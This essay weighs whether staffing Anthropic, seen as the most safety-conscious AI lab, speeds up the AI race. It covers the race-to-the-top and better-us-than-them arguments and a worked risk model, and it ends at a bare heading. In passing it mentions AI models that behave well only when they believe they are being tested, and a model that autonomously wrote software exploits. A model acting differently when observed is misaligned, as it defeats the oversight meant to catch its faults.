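# Whether Staffing the Most Safety-Conscious AI Lab Accelerates the Race

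## What the question asks and how it arose

Anthropic is a company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Many people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe regard it as the most careful of the large AI developers, and some of them have gone to work there for that reason. Their work may make AI safer, but it may also help Anthropic compete to build the most powerful AI, and so push its competitors to move faster. People who study the risks of AI disagree about which effect is larger.

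Suppose an alignment researcher has an offer from Anthropic and an idea for catching models that behave well only when they believe someone is testing them. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses chess to explain why this may get harder as systems improve. People checking the work of a system more able than themselves are like a novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, which is much harder than a grandmaster spotting a novice's.

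The case for her taking the job is that her idea might work. Anthropic would use it to find a fault in its next model before release and train the fault away. She would publish the method, and engineers at Google DeepMind and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would start using it too. A few years later, fewer AI systems anywhere would be doing things that nobody intended.

The same piece of work could also speed up the race. A model that reliably does what its users want is a better product, so banks and software firms buy more of it. Anthropic spends the money on computing power and releases its next model some months sooner than it would have. Managers at OpenAI see customers leaving, so they bring forward their own launch and cut two weeks from the testing. Google DeepMind does much the same. The world then reaches a dangerous level of capability earlier and with less testing, even though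 the researcher never worked on making any model more capable.

Both stories are invented, but each step in them is plausible, and a few terms make the steps easier to follow. The *frontier* is the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds them. A *race* is competition in which each developer's speed puts pressure on the others to go faster or take less care. *Acceleration* means that dangerous levels of capability arrive earlier than they otherwise would, whoever reaches them. Either can happen without the other, since developers in a race might skimp on testing without reaching those levels sooner, and a lab with no close rival could bring the date forward by itself. A *safety hire* is someone who joins a lab mainly to reduce the risks of its models, whatever their job title, so an engineer who joins to protect the models from theft could count.

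Both stories also depend on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the action being judged. The researcher deserves little credit for her method if another team would have found it a month later, and little blame for OpenAI's earlier launch if OpenAI would have brought it forward anyway.

Anthropic does not deny that working at the frontier can accelerate the race. In 2023 it wrote that the need to study large models "forces us to confront a difficult trade-off": safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would confine the most safety-conscious researchers to systems far behind the frontier. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, was blunter in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), conceding that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So the two sides mostly disagree about how large this acceleration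 is and what the world gets in return.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Anthropic grew out of a disagreement over how to build AI. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice president for research. Several of his later co-founders worked there on scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, and then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. In 2020, when OpenAI had recently made a $1 billion deal with Microsoft, some of them talked about leaving. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for TIME magazine, cites one person who spoke with Amodei at the time and said Amodei distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Amodei himself explained the departure more diplomatically, saying that he and his co-founders trusted one another and shared the same values.

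He and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early in 2021. Seven more OpenAI staff soon followed. The founders said they were building large models, rather than only studying other people's, because some dangers might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. They also thought that if such models proved very dangerous, somebody would need convincing evidence of it, which only work on large models could supply.

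The founding already divides people, for understandable reasons. A group that knew how to build frontier models left one lab over questions of trust and set up a second. This added a competitor to the race, but if the founders were right about the need for hands-on research, it also added a lab that would do that research.

Anthropic's staff grew about a hundredfold in a little over four years. It had about 50 people in the summer of 2022, when it finished an early version of Claude and chose not to release it. Headcount rose from 85 to 300 within a single year, apparently 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. When Perrigo visited in 2024, Anthropic had around 500 employees and was still the youngest, smallest and least well-financed of the frontier AI companies. By the end of that year it had roughly 940. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped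 $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's registration filing, reported about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026.

Anthropic is now one of the three leading AI developers, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay it $100,000 a year, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, and it has committed to buying $637 billion of computing. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 it completed the largest stock market listing in history, raising $81.3 billion. Although Anthropic is known for caution, it showed the world the danger of automated hacking earlier in 2026 by building a model capable of it. That model, Mythos, found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating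 system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance.

### How careful is the careful lab?

Anthropic's reputation for safety has several sources. Some of its first employees and funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using quantitative methods, and whose members took catastrophic risks from AI seriously before most people did. The company also published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases its safeguards on its models' capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies.

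Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of others affected by its conduct and against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. This arrangement is unusual, but how much it constrains the company is open to doubt. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust.

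The most recent independent source for a comparison with other companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, similar to American university grades.

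| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

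Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six domains; OpenAI led in risk assessment. That supports the usual label, but less strongly than the ranking alone suggests, because the two companies had the same overall grade the previous winter and differed this time because OpenAI's fell. Anthropic's best grades were for sharing information (B+) and governance (B). Its worst was a D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. OpenAI also got a D+ in that domain, which is the closest to what worries most safety hires.

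The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method also has limits. The graders relied mainly on public information and on what companies chose to report about themselves, so they could not always tell a secretive company from a careless one. A good safety culture that left no documents would earn little credit. The other well-known ratings are not a fully independent check, because the index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from one of them, by the nonprofit SaferAI, and some of its data on safety research from another, AI Lab Watch.

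The most important limit for the researcher with the offer is that none of the index's 37 indicators measures how much a company's work speeds up its rivals. A company could get the best grade in every domain and still be the main source of acceleration. The index is therefore relevant to her hopes for safer models and practices, but hardly relevant to her worry about the race.

Many critics, including Mowshowitz, do not dispute the ranking but ask whether the best lab in this group is good enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture" and argued that a lab can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation demands. On his account, people's opinion of Anthropic depends a good deal on how hard they think the problem is. Anthropic looks good if competent people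 who care about safety can solve it, but if it is much harder than that, things look bad for every lab, including Anthropic.

Others reject the label. On 18 November 2026, the day before the stock market listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement under the headline *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI systems that do a growing share of the work of building their successors, "yet races to build it first". The Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. The list of signatories shows that the people who care most about the danger no longer agree on the label, but it does not settle the factual question about acceleration. *Inside Anthropic's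 culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) likewise described a company losing allies who had helped to make it.

Nate Soares, a long-standing advocate of halting the development of superintelligent AI, wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he had no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he argued that anyone who takes on that job has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary, and that Anthropic's leaders have not done so. Ben Thompson, a business analyst outside the safety movement, argued in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety is itself a hazard, because it gives the company licence to favour its business aggressively.

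### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about Anthropic often conflate three questions: whether it is good that the company exists, that it is ahead, and that one more person joins. Each requires a different counterfactual, so answering one does not answer the others.

Amodei claims that a company run on Anthropic's principles can reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. Testing that claim requires imagining what the founders would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or they might only have made it stronger and left it with one fewer rival. Whether Anthropic's existence reduces risk is mostly a question about the past, since nobody today can choose whether the company gets started, but the answer matters to someone thinking of founding another careful lab.

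Whether it is better for Anthropic to lead than to be, say, six months behind the leader remains an open question. The 2023 argument was against doing safety research on systems *far* behind the frontier. It does not settle this question, because a close follower would have models nearly as large to study. Amodei gives a further reason to lead, which is that a leading company can push the others more strongly towards better practices, although he adds that a company behind the leader can also do this to some extent. So a person could be glad that Anthropic exists and still prefer that it trail slightly.

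The researcher's decision involves a much smaller change. If she declines, Anthropic will still exist and will probably be about as far ahead as before. Someone else may take the job, and she will do something else, perhaps at a university or in government. Her effect therefore can't be estimated by dividing the company's total effect on the world, good or bad, by its 5,300 employees. Even if founding Anthropic intensified the race, hiring her would not repeat that effect, nor could she claim an equal share of the credit if the company's example improved practices elsewhere.

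This is why "Anthropic has the best safety grade, so safety-minded people should work there" and "Anthropic speeds up the race, so they should stay away" are both bad arguments as they stand. Someone might think the company should never have started and still join, because 5,300 people are building powerful models there and too few of them are checking for dangerous behaviour. Someone else might admire the company but turn down a job there because a government testing body needs her more.

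The questions are connected to the extent that the researcher's work makes Anthropic faster or richer. Such work helps move the company further ahead, so whether its lead is good matters a great deal to her. She can largely set that question aside if her work would barely change the company's competitive position.

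## The case that a careful lab at the frontier raises everyone's standards

Anthropic's main defence of working at the frontier is that a careful lab there makes other labs more careful too. The company calls this the *race to the top*, in which it uses competition for staff, customers and reputation to get rivals to adopt safer practices. If this works, a careful lab's benefits extend far beyond its own models and could justify speeding up the race somewhat.

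Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean showing by example that responsible practices are possible, then letting "market-like forces" spread them to the rest of the industry. He rejects the reading people sometimes give the phrase, that it means a sprint to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He accepts that commercial competition also pushes standards down, but thinks the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract that pressure.

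Proponents argue that safety researchers need frontier models to study, and that other developers can copy the techniques those researchers publish. They also argue that rivals will match a lab's good practices because such practices attract staff and customers, and that a leading company can help turn good practices into rules because governments listen to it.

### Why the research needs a frontier lab

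Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety methods may behave differently as models grow. A test that reliably catches a small model lying might miss the same behaviour in a larger one, and developers can find out only by trying it on both. Anthropic's founders also thought some methods would work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles and AI does part of the judging that people would otherwise do. The method is of little use if the model is too weak to judge well.

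Outside researchers can pay to send a model questions and read its replies, but Anthropic said this was not enough. To study a model's internal workings, or how further training changes it, researchers need to work where people are developing such systems. Anthropic also wanted an organisation that could quickly build new safety research into real products.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. This supports the claim that researchers need capable models, but it is awkward for Anthropic's early years, when the company was already using that claim to justify building them. If researchers could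 learn so little about alignment from the models of 2023, much of the benefit of building them must have been preparation for later ones.

The same essay also weakens the idea that a researcher has to join a lab to do this work. It commits Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with access much like an employee's, who check the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training. These evaluators can study a frontier model without working for the company that built it. There are probably few such posts, and they exist only where a frontier lab gives outsiders this access.

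### Publishing the safety work

Anthropic tried to publish research that would help rivals make their models safer without helping them make those models more powerful. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable across tasks, because it did not want to speed up progress. It regularly published work on training models to be honest and harmless, and on checking whether that training had succeeded.

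Copying a published technique takes much less work than inventing one. Anthropic also hoped that other developers would have a commercial reason to invest in alignment work if it made models more valuable, although that added value can speed up the race too.

How much good the copying does depends on how hard alignment is. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, a catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. If the problem is hard but solvable, better methods in every lab might prevent a catastrophe, and Anthropic expected its research to matter most in this case. But if nobody can reliably control a system more intelligent than people, no technique is worth copying. Anthropic's role would then be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

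Acceleration does the most harm in that last case, because it leaves less time to persuade anyone. Anthropic itself warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Labs could therefore keep copying one another's techniques and feel safer without addressing the real problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is pessimistic in roughly this way. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate", so bringing every lab up to it would not justify the acceleration.

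### "Please tell the companies you turned down"

Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down" that X was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X.

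Suppose the alignment researcher with the Anthropic offer also has one from OpenAI, and chooses Anthropic because it publishes long reports on its models' faults. She emails the OpenAI manager who wanted to hire her and tells him why. He may shrug off one refusal, but if four good candidates give him the same reason in one spring, he can raise the problem with his bosses. Publishing such reports would take some staff time, but OpenAI is losing people it badly wants by not doing so, and it starts publishing them. The researcher has contributed to this change with one email, before doing any research at Anthropic.

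On this account, rival labs feel pressure to raise their standards only because people they wanted to hire went to a more careful lab and told them why. If safety-minded candidates all refused to work at Anthropic, its good practices wouldn't help it recruit, and other labs would have less reason to match them. The effect should be largest for candidates whom several labs want, since someone with no other offer has no rival lab to turn down. It also doesn't depend on what the new hire works on. An engineer hired to make Claude more powerful could give rivals the same reason for turning them down and then spend years speeding up the race.

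Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which people pursuing their own interests can produce a good result that none of them planned. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate it because it happens implicitly and in many places at once. That also makes the effect hard to check. Amodei is well placed to see it, but he runs the company whose strategy it would vindicate, and here he doesn't name any practice that spread or any company that adopted one. His case gets some support from a critic, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), who calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed" in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* but concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

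Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. Those companies might still improve their practices for a while, but the improvement would probably fade once managers noticed that the change had not helped them hire anyone.

Safety concerns can also drive people away from Anthropic. Jacob Coxon joined the company for its safety reputation, according to the website The State of AI. He quit in September 2026 over safety concerns, and on the day of the stock market listing he joined a protest outside the company's headquarters. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If people with such concerns stop applying,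 Anthropic will have fewer recruits who can tell its rivals that they chose it for safety reasons.

### Being heard by governments

Lawmakers who want to regulate AI need to know what is technically possible and what it would cost, and a company that has already adopted a practice can tell them. Amodei testified before the US Senate in July 2023. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, he said that techniques such as Constitutional AI help because a company that uses them can tell Congress which principles it trained its model on. In 2024 he told Perrigo that he hoped Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would eventually inspire binding regulation.

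Size and success probably make officials more willing to listen. CA23 also counts this in Anthropic's favour, calling commercial success "extremely useful for policy influence". Amodei's best example is SB 53, a California law on AI safety. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies, he said Anthropic had played a key role in the law when regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in full.

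More recently, on 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Amodei, the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised earlier that month. The timing fits his theory, but it does not show that Anthropic's example led to the accord.

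A government that listens to a company may also come to resent it. Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026). A company can also use its influence for its own benefit. Experts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had given Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

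### What competition can spread, and what it cannot

A practice should spread through competition when its benefits to a lab in staff, customers and reputation outweigh its drawbacks. A published safety policy easily meets this condition. So does a team that studies how models work internally, since it requires some salaries and computing power but attracts good researchers. Embedded evaluators reduce a lab's secrecy, but they need not delay a launch.

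Extra testing time is harder to spread by example. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each have a model ready in March, and both would be content to test until June if the other did the same. Neither loses customers to the other if both wait, but if only Anthropic waits, OpenAI has three months to sign up banks and software firms, some of which will never switch back. Waiting may impress a few recruits, but they are unlikely to make up for the lost customers. Anthropic's example also puts little pressure on OpenAI to wait, because Anthropic's absence makes a March launch more profitable.

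This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly although both would do better by cooperating. Amodei made the same comparison to Perrigo in 2024 and said he wanted to change the industry's incentives until the dilemma disappeared. He may well succeed with practices that are easy to adopt, but judging by his own proposals, he does not seem to expect competition to be enough for practices that take months. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators unilaterally, but wrote that limits on the speed of progress would need coordination across the industry, some of it with government support.

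Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reasoned similarly in February 2026, when the company dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to hold back unsafe models. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports him saying that such one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Customers push labs toward safety less than recruits do, and can even push them away from it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". That is plausible for some kinds of safety. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its records or invent figures, because the bank would bear the loss. It has little reason to pay extra for a model slightly less likely to contribute to a global catastrophe, since nearly all of that harm would fall on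 other people.

Anthropic decided to stop offering *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what a business sends to its models. Keeping records makes it easier to detect misuse, but many businesses do not want anyone else to hold their data. Mowshowitz listed data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's difficult third quarter of 2026. The company later reversed the decision, and Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, cites the reversal as an example of safety policy yielding to competition.

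Competition is worst at spreading the practices that would do most to slow the race, so for those practices the argument depends mainly on governments. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that regulation shapes what markets reward, and that leaving a handful of unregulated companies to fight for customers and investors is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". A defender of Anthropic could agree and add that governments will write better rules if at least one of the companies advising them wants the rules to work.

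### Does the market reward safety or the look of it?

Critics suspect that competition rewards visible safety, whether or not a lab's practices match it, because recruits and customers can read a published safety policy but can't see a manager cut two weeks from a test. The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic could talk about existential risk while giving up very little, and that doing so usefully set it apart from competitors. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, more bluntly calls existential risk the company's marketing department. If these critics are right, rivals who match Anthropic will publish more warnings and policies but otherwise carry on as before.

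One reply is that some of Anthropic's choices have been expensive. In his answer to Calvin, Amodei pointed to strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to the release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, although he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Anthropic's warnings also became riskier to make when it put them in its share filing, because, as The State of AI points out, the company is legally liable for what it tells investors.

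Recruits are also harder to fool than the critics assume. An alignment researcher can judge a technical report and often has friends inside the lab who will tell her what the report omits. Once she joins, she sees the omitted part for herself and can leave if she dislikes it. Coxon did that, and his verdict was more mixed than Trent's. He said the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were advancing.

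Embedded evaluators could narrow the gap further. If outsiders could confirm that a lab ran the tests it promised, job candidates could choose employers on that basis, and rivals would have a reason to run the tests as well as announce them. That would help stop labs from cutting corners in private, but it would not reduce the competitive disadvantage of a three-month delay.

### How far ahead does the careful lab need to be?

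Amodei sees "a real tension" because a lead that gives a company more power to raise its rivals' standards also speeds up the whole field. A successful model that leads a rival to copy Anthropic's safety practices may also lead that rival to launch its next model sooner.

It is less clear how much influence a company would lose by not leading. In October 2026 Amodei told Calvin that the strategy was "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. A month later he wrote in a footnote that it still works for a company that is not in the lead, though not "quite as powerfully". These statements are compatible if a lab needs to be among the leaders but gains only a little by being first. That reading is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin also criticised that comment, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

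If being first adds only a little, the race to the top supports staying close to the frontier but gives little reason to push it forward. A close follower could still do most of the research, and might lose only some of its appeal to recruits and officials. Mowshowitz draws this conclusion, arguing that Anthropic currently draws other labs into a race to build more capable AI as well as a race to the top, when it could pursue the race to the top from second or joint first place. A defender might reply that no lab can control its position so precisely. A company that tries to come second may end up fifth, short of money and computing power, with few people interested in its practices.

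Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, credits the company with important precedents on safety and transparency but worries about how the desire to stay ahead affects its decisions. People who believe that the world is better off with Anthropic in front always have an altruistic reason not to let it fall behind, and Zarkesh found the bar for any decision that risked its lead disturbingly high. Each compromise can then look justified by the good the company will do with that lead later, even when it means giving up a practice that rivals might have copied.

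## The argument that someone will build it anyway

Many people who want Anthropic to stay in front have a simpler reason than the race to the top. They expect somebody to build dangerous AI whatever Anthropic does, and they would rather a careful developer did it first. This is the "better us than them" argument, and it has three premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not the careful developer takes part.
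2. Developers differ in how careful they are, by enough to change the chance of a catastrophe.
3. The outcome depends heavily on the care of whichever developer gets there first, or leads.

The conclusion is that people who fear a catastrophe should strengthen the careful developer, for instance by working there.

Unlike the race to the top, "better us than them" could work even if no rival ever improved its practices. But it works only if Anthropic wins or nearly wins, so it gives a much stronger reason to hurry. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his November 2026 essay, he recalls the "basic, haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI.

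### Rival companies and rival states

"Them" can mean other AI companies or authoritarian governments, especially China's. People often switch between these meanings, although the two versions of the argument involve different dangers and support different choices.

The worry about rival companies is carelessness. Amodei told Perrigo that AI is made from simple components and that "anyone can build it if they have enough money", so a company with fewer scruples could take a careful lab's place. How much safer the world would be with Anthropic ahead depends on which company would lead otherwise. The Future of Life Institute's graders rated Anthropic slightly above OpenAI on safety but far above xAI.

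The worry about authoritarian states is how they would use AI that works as intended. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," and named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. Anthropic argued in a 2026 policy paper that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". A more careful Chinese lab would not remove this worry, and might give the state a more reliable surveillance tool.

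The state version of the argument gives an alignment researcher little reason to choose Anthropic over OpenAI, since a democracy would lead if either company came first. It may not even give the researcher a reason to work at a lab. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei said that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of its lead making its systems safe, whereas evenly matched countries will race. His best guess was that export controls could create such a lead, though he acknowledged that the attempt might be futile. Export controls slow the follower, so they can lengthen a lead without any American lab going faster.

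Critics doubt that the danger from China is as clear as Amodei suggests. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It warns that an American sprint could end with China overtaking anyway, with a war, or with nobody in control of the AI. If the paper is right about China's intentions, the sprint might also provoke the Chinese competition that Americans cite to justify it.

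### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show how much acceleration the argument can bear. Suppose a catastrophe is 15% likely if the careful lab is first and 30% likely if anyone else is, and the careful lab has a one-in-three chance of being first. The total risk is then

(1/3 × 15%) + (2/3 × 30%) = 5% + 20% = 25%.

Without the careful lab the risk would be 30%, so its presence removes five percentage points. But suppose its presence also makes every developer hurry, itself included, and this raises everyone's risk by a fifth. The 15% becomes 18%, the 30% becomes 36%, and the total is

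(1/3 × 18%) + (2/3 × 36%) = 6% + 24% = 30%.

If the careful lab raises everyone's risk by more than a fifth, the world would be safer without it, even though it is twice as safe as its rivals.

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let *r* be the risk when another developer is first, *s* the risk when the careful lab is first, *q* the careful lab's chance of being first, and *a* the proportion by which its presence raises everyone's risk. The careful lab reduces the total risk if

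(1 + *a*) × [*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*] < *r*.

Now let *d* = (*r* − *s*)/*r*, the share of the risk that disappears when the careful lab is first. The part in square brackets equals *r*(1 − *qd*), so dividing both sides by *r* gives (1 + *a*)(1 − *qd*) < 1, or

*a* < *qd* / (1 − *qd*).

In the example, *q* is 1/3 and *d* is 1/2, so *qd* is 1/6 and the limit on *a* is 1/5. The table shows the limit for other inputs, with the risk from other developers kept at 30%.

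| Careful lab's chance of being first | Risk if it is first | Total risk before any speeding up | Rise in everyone's risk that cancels the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 3 | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| 2 in 3 | 15% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 in 3 | 25% | 28.3% | 6% |
| 1 in 10 | 15% | 28.5% | 5% |

The limit does not depend on how dangerous AI is overall. Someone who thinks the risks are 1% and 2% gets the same 20% as someone who thinks they are 15% and 30%, because both think the careful lab halves the risk. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree on whether the careful lab helps if they agree on how much safer it is, how likely it is to be first and how much it makes others hurry.

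Nobody has measured any of those three inputs. People can see which lab is ahead today, but not which will be ahead when AI becomes dangerous. Safety grades roughly rank labs by carefulness, but no one knows how to convert a C+ and a C into probabilities of catastrophe. The effect on everyone's risk is the hardest to estimate, because it requires a comparison with a world without Anthropic. Anthropic's presence could even lower that risk, if the race to the top makes rivals safer by more than competition makes them hasty.

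Some critics hold that it is wrong to run a 15% risk of killing everyone even if somebody else would otherwise run a 30% risk, just as it is still murder to kill one stranger to stop an assassin from killing two. Defenders answer that ordinary prohibitions can give way in extreme conditions, and that few people want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. The nuclear comparison is imperfect, because a country can hold a weapon for decades without using it, whereas a lab has to build the dangerous AI to win this race.

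### How sure is "anyway"?

Anthropic's own history offers some support for the first premise. In 2022 Anthropic, then a small company, decided not to release Claude, but its restraint did not stop others. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began without Anthropic. Amodei told Perrigo that holding back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

That is weaker than showing that nothing could stop them. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", and argues that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Karpf replies that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since governments can change which uses of a technology are profitable. Both may be partly right, but saying that someone will build it "anyway" can hide the importance of timing. Even if someone eventually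 builds very powerful AI, a world that gets it in 2040 has ten more years for alignment research and legislation than one that gets it in 2030.

Recent statements from rival labs also make it harder to assume that they would race at full speed whatever anyone else did. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown that month, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, both responded favourably, as Karpf notes. Such statements are easy to make, and each man may have hoped that the others would slow down first. Still, they suggest that labs race partly because their rivals do, which an agreement could change.

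People who join a lab because they think someone will build powerful AI anyway also make it more likely that someone will. One researcher's decision barely matters, but Anthropic, which did not exist in 2020, now employs thousands of people, and a manager at OpenAI can point to them as competition when a worried colleague suggests stopping.

### Does being first settle the outcome?

The calculation was based on the assumption that the danger is over once the first developer builds its model safely. If other developers reach the same level of capability a few months later, the first lab's care protects the world only from its own model.

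Suppose two careless labs will each build a dangerous system, and each system has a separate 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%. Adding a careful lab whose own system carries a 15% risk raises the total to 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.85), or about 58%, regardless of who finishes first. On these assumptions, a careful lab helps only by replacing a careless one or by making the other systems less dangerous.

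A careful leader might use its own AI to defend against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for this. The leader could, for example, use its model to find and repair weaknesses in banks and power grids before a rival's model attacks them. The first powerful system might also shape what the public and lawmakers expect of later ones. Both are plausible, but both take time, as does extra testing, and a lab that is three months ahead cannot spend six months on safety and keep its lead.

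Long leads seem hard to get. Anthropic's policy paper cites an estimate that China's Huawei would reach only 4% of the total computing capacity of the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese labs remain close to the frontier, partly because they use smuggled chips and American computing power in foreign data centres, according to The Decoder's account of the paper. If such a large hardware advantage has produced only a modest lead in models, a careful American lab will struggle to get far ahead of American rivals that can buy the same chips.

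A short lead could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. A lab three months ahead might use its best model to build a better one, and so on, until nobody could catch up. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, though they also cite analysts who think espionage would wipe out any such advantage. But a lab would also find its own AI hardest to control during such rapid self-improvement, and Amodei wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If those limits worked, a lead of a few months would not grow, and it would matter much less who was first.

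### From DeepMind to Safe Superintelligence

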